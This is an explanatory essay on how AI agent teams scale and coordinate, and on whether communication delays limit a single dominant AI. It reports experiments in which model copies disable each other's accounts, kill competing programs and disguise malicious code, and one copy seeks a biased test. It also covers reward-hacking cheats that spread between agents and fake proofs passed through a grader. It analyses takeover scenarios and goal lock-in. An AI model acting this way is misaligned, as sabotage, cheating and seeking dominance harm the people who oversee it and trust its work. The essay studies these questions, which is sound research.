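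Some of the lost time went on conflicts between agents. Two agents edited the same file at once, one overwrote a file that a teammate had finished, or one started on a function before the function it depended on existed. In one run, three Gemini agents all claimed the first subtask in the first round. One of them planned to round numbers to two decimal places and another to three. The median number of failed tests per run was 19 for self-organised teams and 4 for teams with assigned work.

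Self-organised teams also sent more messages and had more idle rounds, in which an agent talked but completed nothing. One Claude agent reported for 13 consecutive rounds that it was still blocked. As teams grew, they used more tokens but did not get faster.

Assigned work had its own disadvantage, because no other agent could take over from one that was running late. Mieczkowski and colleagues found that the slowest agent in each round took a median of 2.64 seconds longer than the average when work was assigned, and 1.42 seconds longer when agents could pick up whatever remained. Engineers call such slow agents or machines stragglers, and data centres commonly deal with them by giving the same job to two machines and using the first result.

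Mieczkowski and colleagues describe the teams with assigned work as centralised, but no agent was in charge of them. A program assigned the subtasks, and it had the complete list of dependencies before work began. The experiment therefore shows the value of knowing a job's structure in advance, but gives less evidence about whether a team benefits from a leader who has to discover that structure along the way.

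### Splitting a fixed budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams that had the same total computing budget, across 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers. In centralised teams, one agent directed the others. In decentralised teams, all the agents discussed the task with each other. Hybrid teams had a director and some direct discussion.

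The scores below are averages over the models, and the percentages are relative to the single agent.

| Task set | Single agent's score | Best team structure | Worst team structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 0.318 | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 0.629 | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 0.344 | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repairs | 0.522 | −2.1% | −14.9% |
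| Planning in Minecraft | 0.568 | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Across all task sets and team structures, the mean effect of using a team was −0.3%, but the effect varied greatly between tasks. Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read company filings while others look at news or operations, and a director can combine their findings. The Minecraft tasks are harder to divide because each action depends on the one before. A single agent made a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting. A centralised team split the recipe look-up, the inventory check and the crafting among three agents, although the look-up was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory.

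Coordination used much of the token budget. Independent teams used 58% more tokens than a single agent, decentralised teams 263% more, centralised teams 285% more and hybrid teams 515% more. Kim and colleagues also found that teams rarely helped when a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45% of the tasks. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), calls this threshold a practical rule and not a universal principle. In 94% of the configurations on the software and command-line tasks, the threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help.

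This threshold concerns the success rate, and a team that succeeds no more often than one agent may still finish sooner. A superintelligence could therefore gain from parallel work despite the threshold. A fixed budget also puts teams at a disadvantage, because each member gets only part of what a lone agent would have. A developer who buys more computers can add agents without taking anything from the existing ones.

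Other comparisons of scores are similarly mixed. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six published team designs with a single agent, all using GPT-4.1, on 3,302 questions about mathematics, reading, coding and other subjects. The single agent answered 76.65% correctly. One team design reached 79.70%, and the other five scored 1.7 to 8.8 percentage points below the single agent. ChatEval, in which several agents debate an answer, used more than four times as many tokens as the single agent and still did slightly worse. In a sample of 371 arithmetic problems, the debate turned 36 correct first answers into wrong ones and corrected only six.

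The researchers gave every agent the same step limit but did not equalise the teams' token use. A smaller budget therefore cannot explain ChatEval's poor results. Those results also show little about the effect of team size, since the six designs differ in many other ways. *MECoBench* (2026) varies team size from one to five agents, acting in a simulated physical environment with a fixed number of steps. As agents were added, performance generally rose, then levelled off and fell.

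### A hundred agents for twelve hours

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave each agent its own 12 hours, regardless of the number of agents. The 12 tasks ranged from speeding up code for graphics chips to writing formal proofs. A program scored each attempt, and only the best attempt counted.

The simplest arrangement was to let all the agents work separately. This soon brought diminishing returns, and 50 agents achieved between 81% and 100% of the improvement that 100 agents did. Statistics explains why. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is approximately

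μ + σ√(2 ln N)

The approximation is too high for small N. The best of 10 attempts is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2. Each tenfold increase in agents takes ten times as much compute and improves the best result by less than the previous increase did.

Agents did better when they shared their findings on a forum, but only up to a certain team size. On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried large teams, a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64. Ten separate teams of ten beat the single team of 100 on all four tasks, by 8% to 30%. This is probably because agents copy each other. In one run, six of an agent's eight teammates resubmitted its new best solution within ten minutes. Copying spreads good ideas quickly in a small team, but in a large team it soon leaves everybody working on the same approach.

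The evidence on the largest teams is thin, with only one to five runs per size. For teams of 64 or more, the forum's index listed only new and unread posts, so a better forum might have prevented some of the decline.

On all three tasks that Wang and colleagues report, teams of ten agents with a manager scored lower than teams without one, and lower than ten agents working separately. The workers had to wait for the manager and could learn of each other's findings only through it. In van Zandt's models of firms, too, the top office is the slowest part of the hierarchy.

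On a machine-learning task, a lone agent averaged 52.0 after six hours and only 52.7 after twelve. Two agents that shared their findings raised the six-hour average by 5.4 points. They beat the lone agent's twelve-hour score in half the time, so by this measure they were more than twice as fast. Such a speedup is impossible under Amdahl's law, which assumes that one worker and many workers carry out the same steps. Here, the second agent could try a different approach while the first was stuck. Wang and colleagues tested session length only on this task, so the effect may not be common.

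### A thousand agents and Fermat's Last Theorem

The largest well-documented multi-agent run concerns Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete proof that a computer can check line by line. A second run reproduced the result in November. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) compares the two runs.

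| | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Dozens of agents, with a researcher directing them | 1,000 agents, with no researcher directing them |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Text the agents wrote | About 6 billion tokens | About 2 billion tokens |
| Length of the proof | 13 million lines | About 1.9 million lines |

Anthropic's early attempts at the first run failed because the agents lost track of what others had done. The solution was Prove2Me, a platform that stores the project as a graph linking each statement to the smaller statements from which it follows. Agents could request unproved statements that were ready to work on, and each proof had its own file, so agents did not edit one another's work.

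The second team used general-purpose tools instead. One agent was the lead, and was told to split the problem into parts and assign them to the 999 helpers. The agents claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in a common database, which served the same purpose as the booking offices' central diary. Such a database carries out each transaction, or group of changes, completely or not at all, and keeps simultaneous transactions from interfering with each other. A helper can therefore check that a task is free and claim it in one indivisible operation.

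Getting to 1,000 agents required more hardware as well as better coordination. On a single shared machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents ran out of memory, disk space or processing power, and the team had to stop or restart them. Anthropic then gave each agent its own small virtual machine.

The second run was about nine times faster, but other differences between the runs make it hard to tell how much the extra agents contributed. The second run used a newer model, and its agents started with 47 lemmas (smaller results used as steps in a larger proof) that the first team had already proved, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and a list of 59 intermediate milestones. But they had no researcher to direct them, which presumably made the job harder.

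The token counts help separate these influences. The second team needed a third as much text, which would make it three times faster at the same rate of writing. It also wrote about 70 million tokens an hour, compared with the first team's 23 million, which accounts for the other factor of three. But it had perhaps ten to forty times as many agents, depending on how many "dozens" were, so its average agent must have written much less per hour. Some may have been waiting for work, but the counts don't distinguish this from waiting for the proof checker or a slower model.

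A proof with a known outline is also unusually easy to divide, because mathematicians can prove that one milestone implies the next before anyone has proved the earlier one. Once the team had a list of 60 statements, helpers could in principle work on all of them at once and finish in the time the hardest one took. Choosing the right milestones was much more sequential, but Wiles and his predecessors had already done most of that over decades.

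Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 OpenAI agents found a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. The agents had no finished proof to follow. If all of them worked throughout, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for one agent. But they were not necessarily 10,000 times faster than one agent. The total doesn't show whether they built one proof together or made many rival attempts, most of which failed. If they made rival attempts, adding agents mainly raises the chance that one of them succeeds early, and the returns diminish as they did for Wang and colleagues' separate agents.

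### What causes the delays

The speed of light had no noticeable effect on any of these teams. A message crosses a data centre in about a microsecond, while an agent takes seconds to reply, so the delay ratio is far below one. The typical gap between the slowest agent and the average one was 2.64 seconds, long enough for a radio signal to travel to the Moon and back. 1,000 agents could also share one central database because its answers arrived almost at once compared with the time an agent takes to reply.

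The speed of light would start to matter if the agents were much faster. At a million times the speed, the gap between the slowest agent and the average would shrink to 2.64 microseconds, about the time light takes to travel 400 metres and back. For a team spread across a large data centre, distance would then add about as much time to each round as waiting for the slowest agent. A chain of 16 subtasks would still have 16 steps, because the length of the critical path doesn't depend on speed or distance.

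Several of the other delays, including the overloaded machine, the forum with the incomplete index and the early Fermat attempts, come from immature tools. Better software or hardware fixed two of these problems. Some of the weakness also lies in the models. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share a job. Diyi Yang, the senior researcher on that work, attributes this to a lack of social intelligence rather than a lack of coding skill.

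Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that such weaknesses will fade. In most agent teams at the time, engineers wrote prompts that fixed each agent's role, but Epoch AI expects developers to train models to divide work and coordinate for themselves. Parallel work had already cut the time Anthropic's research tool took on complex queries by up to 90%, a speedup of up to ten times.

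Other delays come from dividing the work badly. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents spent two weeks writing a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. At first they worked well in parallel, because the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests and each agent could pick a different one. Then they tried to compile Linux, which was effectively one large test. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so the team was no faster than one agent.

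Carlini got the agents making progress again by changing the test. He used an existing compiler, known to work, for most of the Linux files and the new compiler for only a random selection. If the result failed, the bug had to involve the selected files, so each agent could look for a different bug in different files. This made a task that had looked entirely serial mostly parallel, with the same agents, computers and goal. Some pairs of files still worked separately but failed together, and finding those took another technique.

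Nobody knows how many tasks could be redesigned this way. Epoch AI says it is an open problem what share of tasks divide well, though it believes that most economically relevant ones do. A measured serial fraction depends on both the task and the best known way of dividing it, and a more intelligent system might find a better way.

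## Do the parts of a very large AI remain one agent?

The 16 agents overwrote each other's compiler fixes even though they were copies of one model with the same goal, because sharing a goal is only one kind of unity. The parts of a mind can also have the same beliefs, coordinate their actions or share a single stream of experience, and each of these needs a different amount of communication.

| Kind of unity | What the parts must exchange | How distance affects it |
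|---|---|---|
| Same goals | One copy at the start, then occasional checks | Hardly at all, unless the goals change |
| Same beliefs | All relevant news | Beliefs about distant events are out of date by at least the message delay |
| Coordinated action | Agreement on every choice where parts could conflict | Each such choice takes at least one message delay |
| Single stream of experience | Depends on the theory of consciousness | Some theories imply a maximum size or speed |

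The parts of a system can be unified in one way but not in others. Booking clerks in Madrid and Wellington can share a goal but have different records of what is booked. Rival traders who watch the same prices have similar beliefs but opposed goals.

### Out-of-date minds and federations

Henson's doubt that a large mind can be "of one mind" is mainly about beliefs, since it rests on distant parts having outdated information. In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* he extends the idea to societies. He thinks the Roman Empire broke up partly because its communications failed, and he expects the same to happen to people who run as software at a million times human speed. He calculates that a message to the far side of the Earth's orbit and back would take 2,169 subjective years, which seems to him too long for a single political community. Light actually makes that round trip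 in about 2,000 seconds, or 63 subjective years.

Henson sets the limit for a closely connected community at two subjective seconds per round trip, about what people tolerate on the telephone. At a million times human speed, the community must fit in a sphere 300 metres across. If each mind is the size of a coffee cup and they are arranged in a single layer for cooling, the sphere holds 28 million. Each tenfold increase in speed cuts the population by a factor of 100.

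Two seconds is a reasonable limit on delay for conversation, but political unity can survive much longer delays. Spain ruled the Philippines for more than three centuries, although for most of that time a letter and its reply took over a year. Spain's officials there had to make most decisions themselves, and they sometimes set aside royal orders that did not suit local conditions. The empire kept a common ruler even though its parts shared very little knowledge of current events. For an AI that thinks a million times faster than humans, the equivalent of a year's delay is 32 seconds, long enough for light to travel to the Moon and back 12 times.

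Oblinger bases his case for splitting a large mind into independent agents on his square law for the pathways between threads. These agents might start with identical knowledge and intentions, and might merge what they learn later. But he expects agents of different kinds to perform better, and such agents would be harder to keep aligned.

The square law applies only if every thread must communicate with every other. In a hierarchy, or in a small-world network like the one in Sandberg's Zeus design, each thread has only a few direct links. Oblinger's argument is therefore better evidence that close collaboration must stay local than that a large mind must split into agents with separate purposes.

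### Copied goals need few messages

*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is the best-known case that goals can stay the same for a very long time. It argues that AGI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of values and to build institutions that pursued them for millions of years or more. Computers can store complex values, error correction can repair small faults, and copies in different places can survive large-scale damage. The paper concludes that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could interrupt such an institution.

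An example shows how powerful error correction is. Suppose a mind keeps nine copies of a trillion-bit description of its goals, and each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between daily checks. At each check, the mind restores every bit to the value that most copies have. It gets a bit wrong only if at least five copies of that bit flip on the same day, which has a probability of about

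126 × (10⁻⁶)⁵ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻²⁸

where 126 is the number of ways to choose five copies out of nine. Over a million years, the chance of getting even one of the trillion bits wrong is about one in 20 million. The copies need to communicate only once a day, so some could be on Mars.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a software bug or a successful attacker could change all nine copies at once. It also covers only the stored description, not the AI's understanding of it. A mind that runs a million times faster than a human would experience about 2,700 years between daily checks, and its understanding of the description could change a great deal in that time.

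Current language models store both their knowledge and their dispositions in their weights, the numbers they learn in training, so further training can change both. An AI that kept its goals entirely separate from everything else it learned could update its knowledge without changing its goals.

A mind may also want to revise its goals, or at least its interpretation of them. Its parts then need to adopt the same revision, which is a consensus problem. This is easy if revisions are rare, because the mind can wait for even its most distant parts to reply.

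### Identical models with different goals

Copies of a model will not necessarily pursue the same goal. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of one model had instructions to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times for each model, for four hours each time.

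Copies of every model soon began to treat each other as deliberate obstacles. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised malicious code as another copy's work. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some of them one copy had first locked the others out. Some Mythos 5 copies settled the dispute with a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers abandoned their original instructions. However, one copy looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour its own language.

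The three copies had the same weights, but their immediate goals came from their instructions. A designer could avoid much of the conflict by giving them all one overall goal and describing each task as part of it. The researchers deliberately gave the copies contradictory orders, so the experiment is not evidence that copies develop conflicting goals on their own.

### Drift that spreads through messages

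Copies with the same instructions can come to behave differently. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. An agent could report the fault or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected. The instructions forbade cheating. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, most of them running on the model gpt-5.6-luna.

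When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work. Of those who saw that an automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work. In each network, one agent was planted to cheat and 64 were planted to be honest. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the others who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

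The planted cheater had only six neighbours among the 191 unplanted agents, so direct copying explains at most 3 of the initial 11 percentage points of cheating. Some agents may have cheated because they saw honest neighbours fail the test. In a separate experiment, 14% cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none when the record was empty.

These agents started with the same weights and instructions, and they diverged because they read different messages. Further messages then spread the cheating, which made the group more uniform. But when honest agents warned their neighbours about the faulty test, cheating was at 12% after three rounds instead of 30%.

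The weights stayed fixed, so the change lay mostly in each agent's context, the text it had read so far. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Restarting from a clean copy therefore removed most of the drift, which supports Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's case for stored originals. A mind whose weights changed as it learned could not be reset this way without losing what it had learned. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats would cause lasting misalignment if they entered a shared memory or training data.

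Susceptibility also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

Some swarms of agents split instead of converging on the same behavior. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind experiment with 100 agents, in which one agent found a way to get fake proofs past an automatic grader. The trick spread through a shared library, and in one run it helped the swarm clear its last 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents resisted by auditing the fakes, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no tools to enforce the rules.

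### Agreeing and pooling knowledge

In theory, the parts of a very large AI can keep their beliefs nearly the same by sharing much less than everything they know. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two rational agents start with the same probabilities and their current estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that both know the estimates, both know that they know them, and so on. In 2005 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that two such agents can bring their estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1 within ε of each other, with high probability, by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much evidence each has. For a gap of 0.01, around 10,000 bits are enough, ignoring constant factors. Copies of one mind also meet the condition of equal starting probabilities more easily than people do.

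Agents can agree without using all their evidence. Suppose two agents each see the result of a different fair coin toss and have to estimate the chance that the results match. Each estimates one half whatever it sees, so they agree from the start and learn nothing by comparing estimates, although together they have enough information to be certain. They can find the answer only if one tells the other what it saw.

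Anthropic tested whether agents pool their evidence. Groups of four copies of a model chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring or buying property, with 400 runs per model. The facts known to the whole group favoured the worse option, while facts that only individual members knew favoured the better one. After discussion, most models' groups gave the better option a majority in only 17% to 36% of runs, below the 50% expected from a single coin toss for the whole group. One agent with all the facts chose the better option close to 100% of the time. The exception was Mythos 5, whose groups chose correctly in about 85% of runs.

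Bandwidth and latency can't explain these failures, because the agents were free to talk and had few facts to share. Anthropic compares the failures to those of human groups, in which people often don't mention facts that only they know, or stop pressing them once a consensus has formed. Teaching copies to trust each other more would help only up to a point, since a faulty copy could then mislead the rest.

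Genewein and colleagues describe a much closer kind of collective in their report on superintelligence. Very large numbers of nearly identical sub-agents would continuously share knowledge over long distances and cooperate to an extreme degree, somewhat like the Borg in *Star Trek*. Besides exchanging text, a copy that learned something could send out the resulting changes to its weights, and all the copies could apply the average of such changes. Other agents could then benefit from a fact even if the agent that learned it hadn't realised it was important.

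Even this collective would not have identical beliefs at every moment. If two copies on opposite sides of the Earth ran a million times faster than humans, each would lack at least the last 19 subjective hours of the other's experience. That gap would be serious in a fight, but in most other work it would resemble the gap between colleagues who talk once a day, and most people would say such colleagues still work for the same organisation.

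Genewein and colleagues also consider the opposite arrangement, in which very diverse specialists organise themselves through market-like competition. This is closer to Oblinger's federation. Human groups benefit from specialisation as well as from parallel work, but it is not yet known whether a group of near-identical language models can get the same benefits. If it can't, a large mind might need more varied parts to become more capable.

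### Acting alike and acting together

Identical copies of an AI have their own coordination problem. In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin proved that identical deterministic processors in a ring cannot elect a leader without distinct names. When they run in step, each does what the others do, so if one declares itself leader, they all do. An AI can easily avoid this by numbering its copies or having them make random choices, but it has to make them differ in some way.

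Current agents have a similar problem. When Anthropic started 30 copies of a model at once to build a game, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that tried to submit a job 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Behaving alike helps copies when they need to match, as in the tests of tacit coordination, but here they needed to make different choices.

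De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied a case where matching was all that mattered. *Science Advances* published a version of the study in 2026. Each agent began with one of two meaningless options. The researchers then picked one agent at a time, showed it everybody else's current choice and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and nothing in the instructions told them to agree. For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing the first option closely followed

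P = ½(1 + tanh(βm))

Here m is the share of agents backing the first option minus the share backing the second, and β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If β is zero, agents choose at random.

The formula also shows why large groups have more trouble becoming unanimous. When almost all agents have chosen one option, the probability that an agent picks the other is about e^(−2β). In a group of N agents, about Ne^(−2β) will therefore be out of line at any moment. Unanimity comes easily only if this number is below one, which requires

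β > ½ ln N

For 1,000 agents, β has to exceed about 3.5. In most models, β fell as the group grew, which gave each a critical size: about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest number tested. Beyond the critical size, the time needed to reach unanimity grows exponentially with the number of agents.

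The choice in this experiment had no right answer and no consequences. In Öz (2026), *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, De Marzo presents this kind of agreement as one building block of cooperation, and does not claim that agents are ready for complicated joint projects. The experiment also gave every agent a complete, current list of the others' choices, which a widely spread mind lacks. If two distant halves of a group each saw mostly their own members' choices, they could settle on different options before much news arrived from the other half. When 1,000 agents each read 999 choices, they read about a million entries per round, so the amount of reading grows with the square of the group's size, as the number of Oblinger's pathways does.

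Unanimous groups can also be wrong, as AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* points out. A related study described by City St George's, a university in London, found that a group's choice can differ from what its members prefer individually. For one pair of words, individual Llama agents preferred one, but groups of six or more settled on the other. Genewein and colleagues similarly raise the possibility that automated corporations could have beliefs and motives distinct from those of their AI agents. So even if all the parts of an AI have the same goals, the whole may not pursue them.

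### A single stream of experience

Claims about unified experience depend on a theory of consciousness, and none is generally accepted. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. An Earth-sized mind could have a single global workspace, but each broadcast would take up to 42 milliseconds even at light speed, so its experience could not run much faster than a human's.

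Integrated information theory ties consciousness to integration, or how strongly a system's parts affect one another as a whole. Under the theory, only the most integrated of several overlapping systems is conscious. A mind with dense local clusters and sparse long-distance links would then probably contain many separate experiences and no overall one. The theory also implies that conventional digital computers have almost no consciousness, whatever software they run.

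A broader functionalist view holds that experience depends only on what a system's parts do, so a slow system could have the same experience as a fast one. On this view, delay alone would not divide a mind. None of these theories determines whether the parts can work together, since people with separate experiences often pursue a common goal.

### From today's agents to a superintelligence

Developers have trained most current models to work for a user and given them little practice working with copies of themselves. Epoch AI expects this to change, and results already vary a lot between models. Anthropic had teams of up to 80 agents build a fantasy game over 12 hours. Every team's game was bad, but the teams differed in how many of their proposed changes ended up in the shared code. Teams of Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 left most of their changes unmerged, often because the changes conflicted.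 Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 worked on shared files and still merged most of its changes.

However, more capable models do not reliably cooperate better. Anthropic found that its Mythos models often quickly locked out the other copies before making peace with them. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, the more capable models generally followed the majority more strongly. That helps a group choose between meaningless options, but it could make an agent more likely to give in when it is the only one with the decisive fact.

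Current agents also learn about each other mostly through text. Copies of a superintelligence might be able to inspect one another's weights and memories, confirm that each copy was running the agreed program, and restore any that was not. This would remove much of the guesswork that led to the fights over the Python program.

The experiments are least informative about the effects of distance, because messages between the agents took almost no time compared with the agents' thinking. The agents failed because of poor judgement, conflicting instructions and bad examples, all of which better training might fix. A planet-sized mind running a million times faster than a human might have none of these faults, but its distant parts would still have to act on outdated information about each other.

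## Do the limits make a single dominant AI less likely?

An AI whose distant parts have outdated information about each other might still dominate everyone else, as some empires with slow communications dominated whole regions. Takahashi (2018 in Japanese, 2023 in English) argues that distance makes such dominance hard to achieve, particularly by taking over more and more computers. His argument is more convincing about gaining power than about keeping it, because an AI that already rules can station loyal copies of itself wherever trouble might start.

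### Four scenarios and six constraints

Takahashi describes four long-term outcomes:

- In the singleton scenario, one agent improves itself until it has a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom uses that phrase for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Takahashi is more specific, and requires an effective countermeasure to every possible move by the agent's opponents.
- In the multipolar scenario, such a lead is technically possible, but treaties or other outside factors stop every agent before it gets there.
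- In the ecosystem scenario, agents reach a performance limit before any of them could dominate. Many agents coexist and depend on one another, and nobody can shut them down, just as nobody could now shut down the internet.
- In the upper-bound scenario, AI never learns to operate without human instructions.

The multipolar and ecosystem scenarios are both multipolar in the usual sense, but a shift in power could produce a singleton only in the multipolar scenario.

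Six constraints determine which scenario comes about.

| Constraint | How it could hold an AI back |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Building an AI that copes with unfamiliar situations alone may cost too much |
| Improving its own structure | The AI may be unable to design a better mind that runs on the same computing power |
| Thermodynamic efficiency | Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy |
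| Updating physical infrastructure | Better hardware requires experiments, which take as long as the physical processes they study |
| Relative advantage | Rivals respond, so the AI has to predict them |
| Locality | The distance between the AI's main parts limits how fast it can respond |

To become a singleton, an agent has to overcome or avoid all six. Takahashi sees two ways to do it. In an outward intelligence explosion, the agent takes control of most of the world's computing resources. In an inward one, it rebuilds its own hardware so that a small initial lead grows exponentially. Locality and relative advantage obstruct the outward route.

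### Why more computers might not be enough

The case against the outward route has five steps:

1. Agents that control similar amounts of matter and energy compete mainly by predicting one another.
2. To stay ahead, an agent must predict further into the future than its rival's response time and the delays in communication.
3. For many problems, the work grows polynomially or exponentially with the number of variables, so extra computing power generally brings only logarithmic gains. A secure lead therefore requires many times more computing power than any rival has.
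4. An agent that acquires that much computing power has to spread out, which slows its responses.
5. The agent can place copies near its rivals in advance, but copies that make decisions together also have to communicate. Takahashi uses the CAP and FLP theorems to argue that there is an upper limit on the response speed such a group can guarantee.

He concludes that an agent can't keep increasing its relative advantage just by adding copies.

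Steps 3 and 4 reinforce each other, because the agent needs far more computing power but has to wait longer to use it. How much the waiting is worth depends on the problem. If an answer is due within time T, the computers close enough to help can do an amount of work proportional to T⁴. Suppose that predicting events a time h ahead takes work proportional to hᵏ. The furthest the agent can predict then grows as

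h ∝ T^(4/k)

If k is below 4, foresight grows faster than the waiting time, so the agent benefits from using more distant computers. If k is above 4, the waiting time grows faster, and the agent falls further behind as it spreads out. If the machine must shed its heat continuously, the work grows only as T³, so the threshold for k falls to 3.

If predicting each further step doubles the work, spreading out adds almost no foresight. Takahashi's argument is therefore strong for contests in which each move allows many replies, but much weaker for tasks like tracking a missile, where the work grows slowly with the length of the forecast.

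### What light speed, FLP and CAP each contribute

The argument from light speed holds. Takahashi applies it to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge's idea that a computer network might "awaken" as a superintelligence. He expects such a mind to respond too slowly to have much power to predict or control events. One-way links to distant sensors and machines delay the information it receives and the actions it takes, though they don't slow its thinking.

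The limit applies only to responses that use the distant computers. A local copy acting alone can respond as quickly as a nearby independent rival with the same hardware.

FLP and CAP add no speed limit, because they restrict only what a system can guarantee. Kleppmann points out in *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) that if every break in the network eventually ends, a consistent system can wait for the repair and still count as available. The CAP proof therefore works only if some breaks might never end.

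Kleppmann proposes examining how the time each operation takes depends on network delay. Linearizability and sequential consistency require some operations to slow down as delay grows, but causal consistency, which ensures that no part of the system sees an effect before its cause, does not. If copies of an AI needed only causal consistency, they could answer immediately at any distance and exchange updates later.

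The COPS database keeps data strictly consistent within each data centre and causally consistent between data centres. A dominant AI could be organised the same way, with close agreement within each site and delayed updates between sites. It would still have trouble managing resources that can't be divided between sites.

Without FLP and CAP, the argument can still rest on the speed of light and the difficulty of prediction. Takahashi considers the speed of light a much stricter limit than thermodynamics, which reversible computing might get around.

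His conclusion also depends on the assumptions that technology spreads at a constant rate and that temporary imbalances of power even out. But he allows for a "frozen accident", in which one agent gains a near-decisive lead by chance and makes it permanent before the others catch up. Communication delays on Earth would do little to prevent this if rivals needed weeks or months to catch up.

An agent that improves its own hardware can also avoid the locality constraint, because it can stay small. If a mind running a million times faster than a human tolerated the same signal delay as the brain, relative to its speed, it could fit in a building 30 metres wide. In a race between AIs, distance would hold back a compact agent with better hardware less than one that relied on computers around the world. The compact agent might then become a singleton.

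### Fast minds and slow empires

Cannell made a different argument against singletons in his 2011 essay on fast minds. He divided the time a message takes by a millisecond, roughly the shortest interval between a neuron's signals. In the ancient world, this ratio was more than a billion for long-distance messages, and languages and cultures drifted apart. Today it is about a hundred, and he thinks languages and cultures have begun to converge. Minds running a million times faster than ours would raise the ratio to about 100 million, and minds running a billion times faster would raise it to about 100 billion. At that speed, he wrote, strong singletons, global governments and even modern markets would be "unlikely or impossible".

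Cannell's historical comparison supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. He matched a ratio of 10⁸ to the Roman Empire and to America before the Civil War, but both were large political units. The figure is also too low for Rome, because a ratio of 10⁸ means a delay of little more than a day, while news took weeks to cross the empire. By his measure, an AI spread around the Earth and running a million times faster than a human would be better connected than Rome was.

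The research institute Forethought's August 2026 essay on governing space colonies, *A nightwatchman on every probe*, uses empires as a rough benchmark. It cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months, the time a nineteenth-century ship took to sail from England to Australia. Spain's rule over the Philippines suggests that even longer delays are manageable. A signal takes about 0.1 seconds to reach the far side of the Earth through fibre, which would feel like three months to a mind running 80 million times faster than a human. A signal to Mars would feel that long to a mind running 6,000 to 44,000 times faster than a human, depending on the planets' positions. For a signal to the nearest star to feel that long, the mind would have to run 17 times slower than a human.

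For an AI running at a billion times human speed, a signal's round trip to the far side of the Earth would take more than six subjective years. Cannell's claim is more plausible at that speed, but heat and energy limits make such a speed very hard to reach.

How much changes before a message arrives probably matters more than how fast an AI thinks. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) predicts that civilisations spread over several planetary systems would become separate cultures that share an origin but cannot coordinate, because their technology and customs change faster than messages can travel between them. An AI with error-corrected goals might think very fast while its aims hardly changed. Its knowledge and weapons could still change quickly, so distant copies might agree on their purpose but be unprepared for each other's inventions.

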